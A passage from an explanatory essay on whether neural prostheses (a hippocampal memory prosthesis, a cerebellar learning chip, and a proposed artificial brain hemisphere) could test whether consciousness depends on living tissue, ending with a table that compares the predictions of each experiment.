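Even if all these experiments succeeded, and a recently deafened person heard perfectly on the first day through an electronic cochlea, someone who thinks consciousness needs living tissue would not be surprised. On most theories, hair cells and photoreceptors cause experience but do not realize it, so replacing them cannot show what a realizer has to be made of. Kiverstein and Farina's view that experience can extend into a device is an exception, but the experiments measure only how well the device and brain work together, so they would not test that view either.

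A direct test would have to replace tissue that might be part of what realizes conscious experience. Some devices already work deeper in the brain, but none replaces tissue likely to have that role.

### A prosthesis for memory

The hippocampus, deep in each temporal lobe, helps form lasting memories. One of its regions, CA3, sends signals to another, CA1, which passes them towards the rest of the brain. The hippocampal prosthesis that Theodore Berger, Dong Song and their colleagues developed predicts CA1's response from recordings of CA3, then stimulates CA1 in the predicted pattern. For each subject, they fit the prediction model to recordings made during a memory task.

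The clearest case of replacement comes from rats. According to the review *Memory Prosthesis*, researchers chemically damaged the connections between CA3 and CA1 in rats trained on a memory task. The rats succeeded more than 90% of the time with the device and less than half the time without it. The device replaced the function of the damaged connections, while the living cells on either side remained.

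In people, the prosthesis has only assisted a hippocampus that still partly works. The volunteers are epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in their brains to help doctors locate their seizures. USC Viterbi's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports that stimulation improved their memory by 37% over baseline.

Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, tested whether the pattern of stimulation mattered. Patients saw an image while receiving four seconds of stimulation in a pattern meant to match it, stimulation in a random or mismatched pattern, or no stimulation. At least 15 minutes later, they had to recognise the images. Thirteen of the 24 stimulated patients received patterns from the CA3-to-CA1 model, and some received patterns designed for categories of image, such as animals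 or tools.

| History of head injury | Matched pattern | No stimulation | Random or mismatched pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 71% | 72% |
| Repeated or mild to moderate | 75% | 65% | 62% |
| Serious | 81% | 71% | 60% |

Only the matched patterns helped, so the benefit probably didn't come from electrical stimulation in general. But the groups were small, and the analysis left out images of buildings, for which the category patterns had made memory worse.

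Later results were also mixed. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) gave 14 patients a fixed stimulation pattern for each of five image categories. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the patient-category combinations, and got worse in about a third of those. In *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn against generalising from such small groups.

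Another kind of device, closer to clinical use, stimulates the brain when recordings suggest that memory is working poorly. It is not designed to supply the hippocampus's output. *Biomarker-Guided Brain Stimulation for Memory Loss* reports that the stimulation helped in a double-blind study of 47 patients with temporary electrodes. In March 2026, US regulators gave an implant for memory loss after brain injury a "breakthrough" designation, according to Penn Today's *A ‘breakthrough’ to restore memory* (2026). The designation speeds up review but does not approve the device for sale.

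A memory prosthesis that helps someone remember an image must cause plasticity in the biological part of the brain, because storing a memory is itself a lasting change in nerve tissue. Roeder and colleagues' patients received the different kinds of stimulation within the same session, so gradual adaptation cannot easily explain why matched patterns did better. Over months of use, however, stimulation might strengthen the patient's own connections and improve memory even when the device is off.

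In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, stimulation patterns derived from trained rats improved the performance of rats without the same training. This suggests that a device can supply a useful pattern that the recipient has not learned, although the recipients' brains still had to make use of the patterns.

Even a complete artificial hippocampus would probably not settle the question of substrate. People with severe damage to the hippocampus on both sides can hardly form new lasting memories, yet they remain conscious, so few theories treat the hippocampus as necessary for experience in general.

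### A chip that learned in place of the cerebellum

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps animals learn to time their movements. If a puff of air repeatedly hits a rat's eye just after a noise, the rat learns to blink when it hears the noise. In *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis* (2015), Hogri, Bamford and colleagues used a chip to do this learning in three anaesthetised rats.

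Electrodes in the brainstem detected the rat's responses to the noise and the puff. After each noise, the chip produced a signal that started at a certain height and steadily decayed. When the signal fell below a threshold, the chip stimulated the nerve cells that close the eyelid. Let w be the strength of the chip's one artificial synapse, which set the starting height, s(t) the shape of the decay and θ the threshold. The rat blinked at the time t when:

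w × s(t) = θ

Suppose s falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 over 400 milliseconds, and θ is 0.6. If w is 1.3, the signal never falls below 0.65, so the rat does not blink. If w is 1, the rat blinks after 320 milliseconds, and if w is 0.96, it blinks after 300.

The chip learned by changing w. When it detected the noise and the puff together, it lowered w, which made the blink earlier. When it detected the noise alone, it raised w, which delayed the blink and eventually prevented it. Once a blink came early enough to overlap with the puff, electrical interference from the stimulation kept the chip from detecting the puff, so it raised w again. These opposing changes kept the blink near the time of the puff, which came 300 milliseconds after the noise began.

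| Rat | First blink | Trials with a blink late in training | Average time of blink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trial 53 | 45.2% | 313 ms |
| 2 | Trial 56 | 22.5% | 342 ms |
| 3 | Trial 17 | 50% | 169 ms |

When the puffs stopped, two rats stopped blinking altogether, and the third still blinked on 10% of trials at the end. Hogri and colleagues attribute much of the variation to how reliably the chip detected the noise and the puff.

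In this experiment, the chip could learn while anaesthesia limited the rats' brains. Anaesthetised rats do not produce learned blinks, and these rats blinked only when the chip stimulated them. Hogri and colleagues could not rule out plasticity in the brain regions that sent signals to the chip, but the chip's detection of events did not change systematically over time. Learning in the rats' brains is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

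The experiment modestly supports the functionalist's reply that artificial parts could reorganise themselves instead of relying on living tissue to reorganise. The support is modest because the chip had one adjustable synapse, while the cerebellum may use hundreds of thousands or more for the same kind of learning. The researchers also set the size of the chip's learning steps in advance so that it would produce well-timed blinks within 60 trials.

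Plasticity would be harder to rule out in an awake animal, whose brain could learn alongside the chip. Changing brain signals are also a practical problem. In related work on anaesthetised rats, Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues (2014), in *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System*, found that drifting background activity made the artificial circuit's learning unstable, and redesigned it to cope. In *Effective cerebellar neuroprosthetic control after stroke*, a recent study with a different aim, rats used signals from their own cerebellum to control a device, so nothing artificial replaced the cerebellum.

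Hogri's experiment also has no direct bearing on consciousness. The rats were deeply anaesthetised, and a chip could time a blink whether or not consciousness depends on its substrate.

### Joining a living hemisphere to an artificial one

In *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis* (2014), the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe suggested replacing a likely part of the realizer by connecting an artificial brain hemisphere to a living one. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. Roger Sperry's observations of such patients suggested that each hemisphere then has its own stream of consciousness. Each hemisphere normally handles the opposite half of the visual field, so Watanabe's experiment would test whether the subject sees anything in the artificial hemisphere's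 half.

In *Creating Conscious Machines* (2024), Watanabe argues that researchers should connect a machine to their own brains to see for themselves whether it is conscious. The Practical Ethics blog describes a version in which surgeons cut the connections between the hemispheres, insert electrodes at the cut, and join each living hemisphere to an artificial one. The experiment remains a proposal, but the University of Tokyo's *Research and Development of Machine Consciousness* describes preliminary steps, such as training an artificial network and checking how well it recognises images and how closely its activity resembles that of a mammal's brain.

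The subject should see the whole scene if experience can occur in the artificial hemisphere, and only half of it if experience requires living tissue. Whether the subject could report the missing half depends on how closely the artificial hemisphere reproduces the biological one.

If an artificial hemisphere sends exactly the signals a living one would, the remaining living hemisphere and the rest of the body will behave as they would have with its natural counterpart. The subject will say that the whole scene is visible, whether or not the artificial half has any experience. Chalmers's reply to Searle applies here, so being the subject would not settle the question either.

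If the artificial hemisphere's signals are inexact, the subject might notice that something is missing. But the living hemisphere might also learn to interpret those signals and produce an experience of the missing half of the scene by itself, much as blind people learn to perceive distant objects through vibrations on the skin. A subject who saw the whole scene within seconds would not have needed much new learning. Even then, the experience could take place entirely in living tissue, because the living hemisphere would already have spent decades interpreting signals from its natural counterpart.

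A control experiment could replace the artificial hemisphere with a simple device that replays signals recorded from it. If the subject still saw the whole scene, the living hemisphere would probably be producing the experience. But if half the scene disappeared, this might only be because a recording cannot respond to the living hemisphere.

### What each experiment can decide

The table compares the expected result of each experiment if the brain's learning produced the improvement with the expected result if something else did. The last column covers what substrate independence and substrate dependence predict. Where both predict the same result, the experiment cannot decide between them, however well it separates the brain's learning from other changes.

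| Experiment | If the brain's learning produces the gain | If the device or its contact with tissue produces it | Predictions about substrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop learning | Little improvement | Normal improvement | Same |
| Imitate natural signals | Higher start, smaller gain | Higher start, similar gain | Same |
| Let the device learn | Original program works better than before, with contact unchanged | Original program works no better, unless contact has improved | Same |
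| Swap codes | Each group does better with its own code | Both groups do better with the same code | Same |
| Use a living replacement | Both groups improve | Only implant group improves | Same |
| Memory prosthesis | Memory also improves with device off | Memory improves only with device on | Same |
| Cerebellar chip | Recorded brain signals change during learning | Signals stay stable while the chip's synapse changes | Same |
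| Artificial hemisphere | Missing half appears gradually | Missing half appears at once | Same reports if signals are exact; may differ at first if not |
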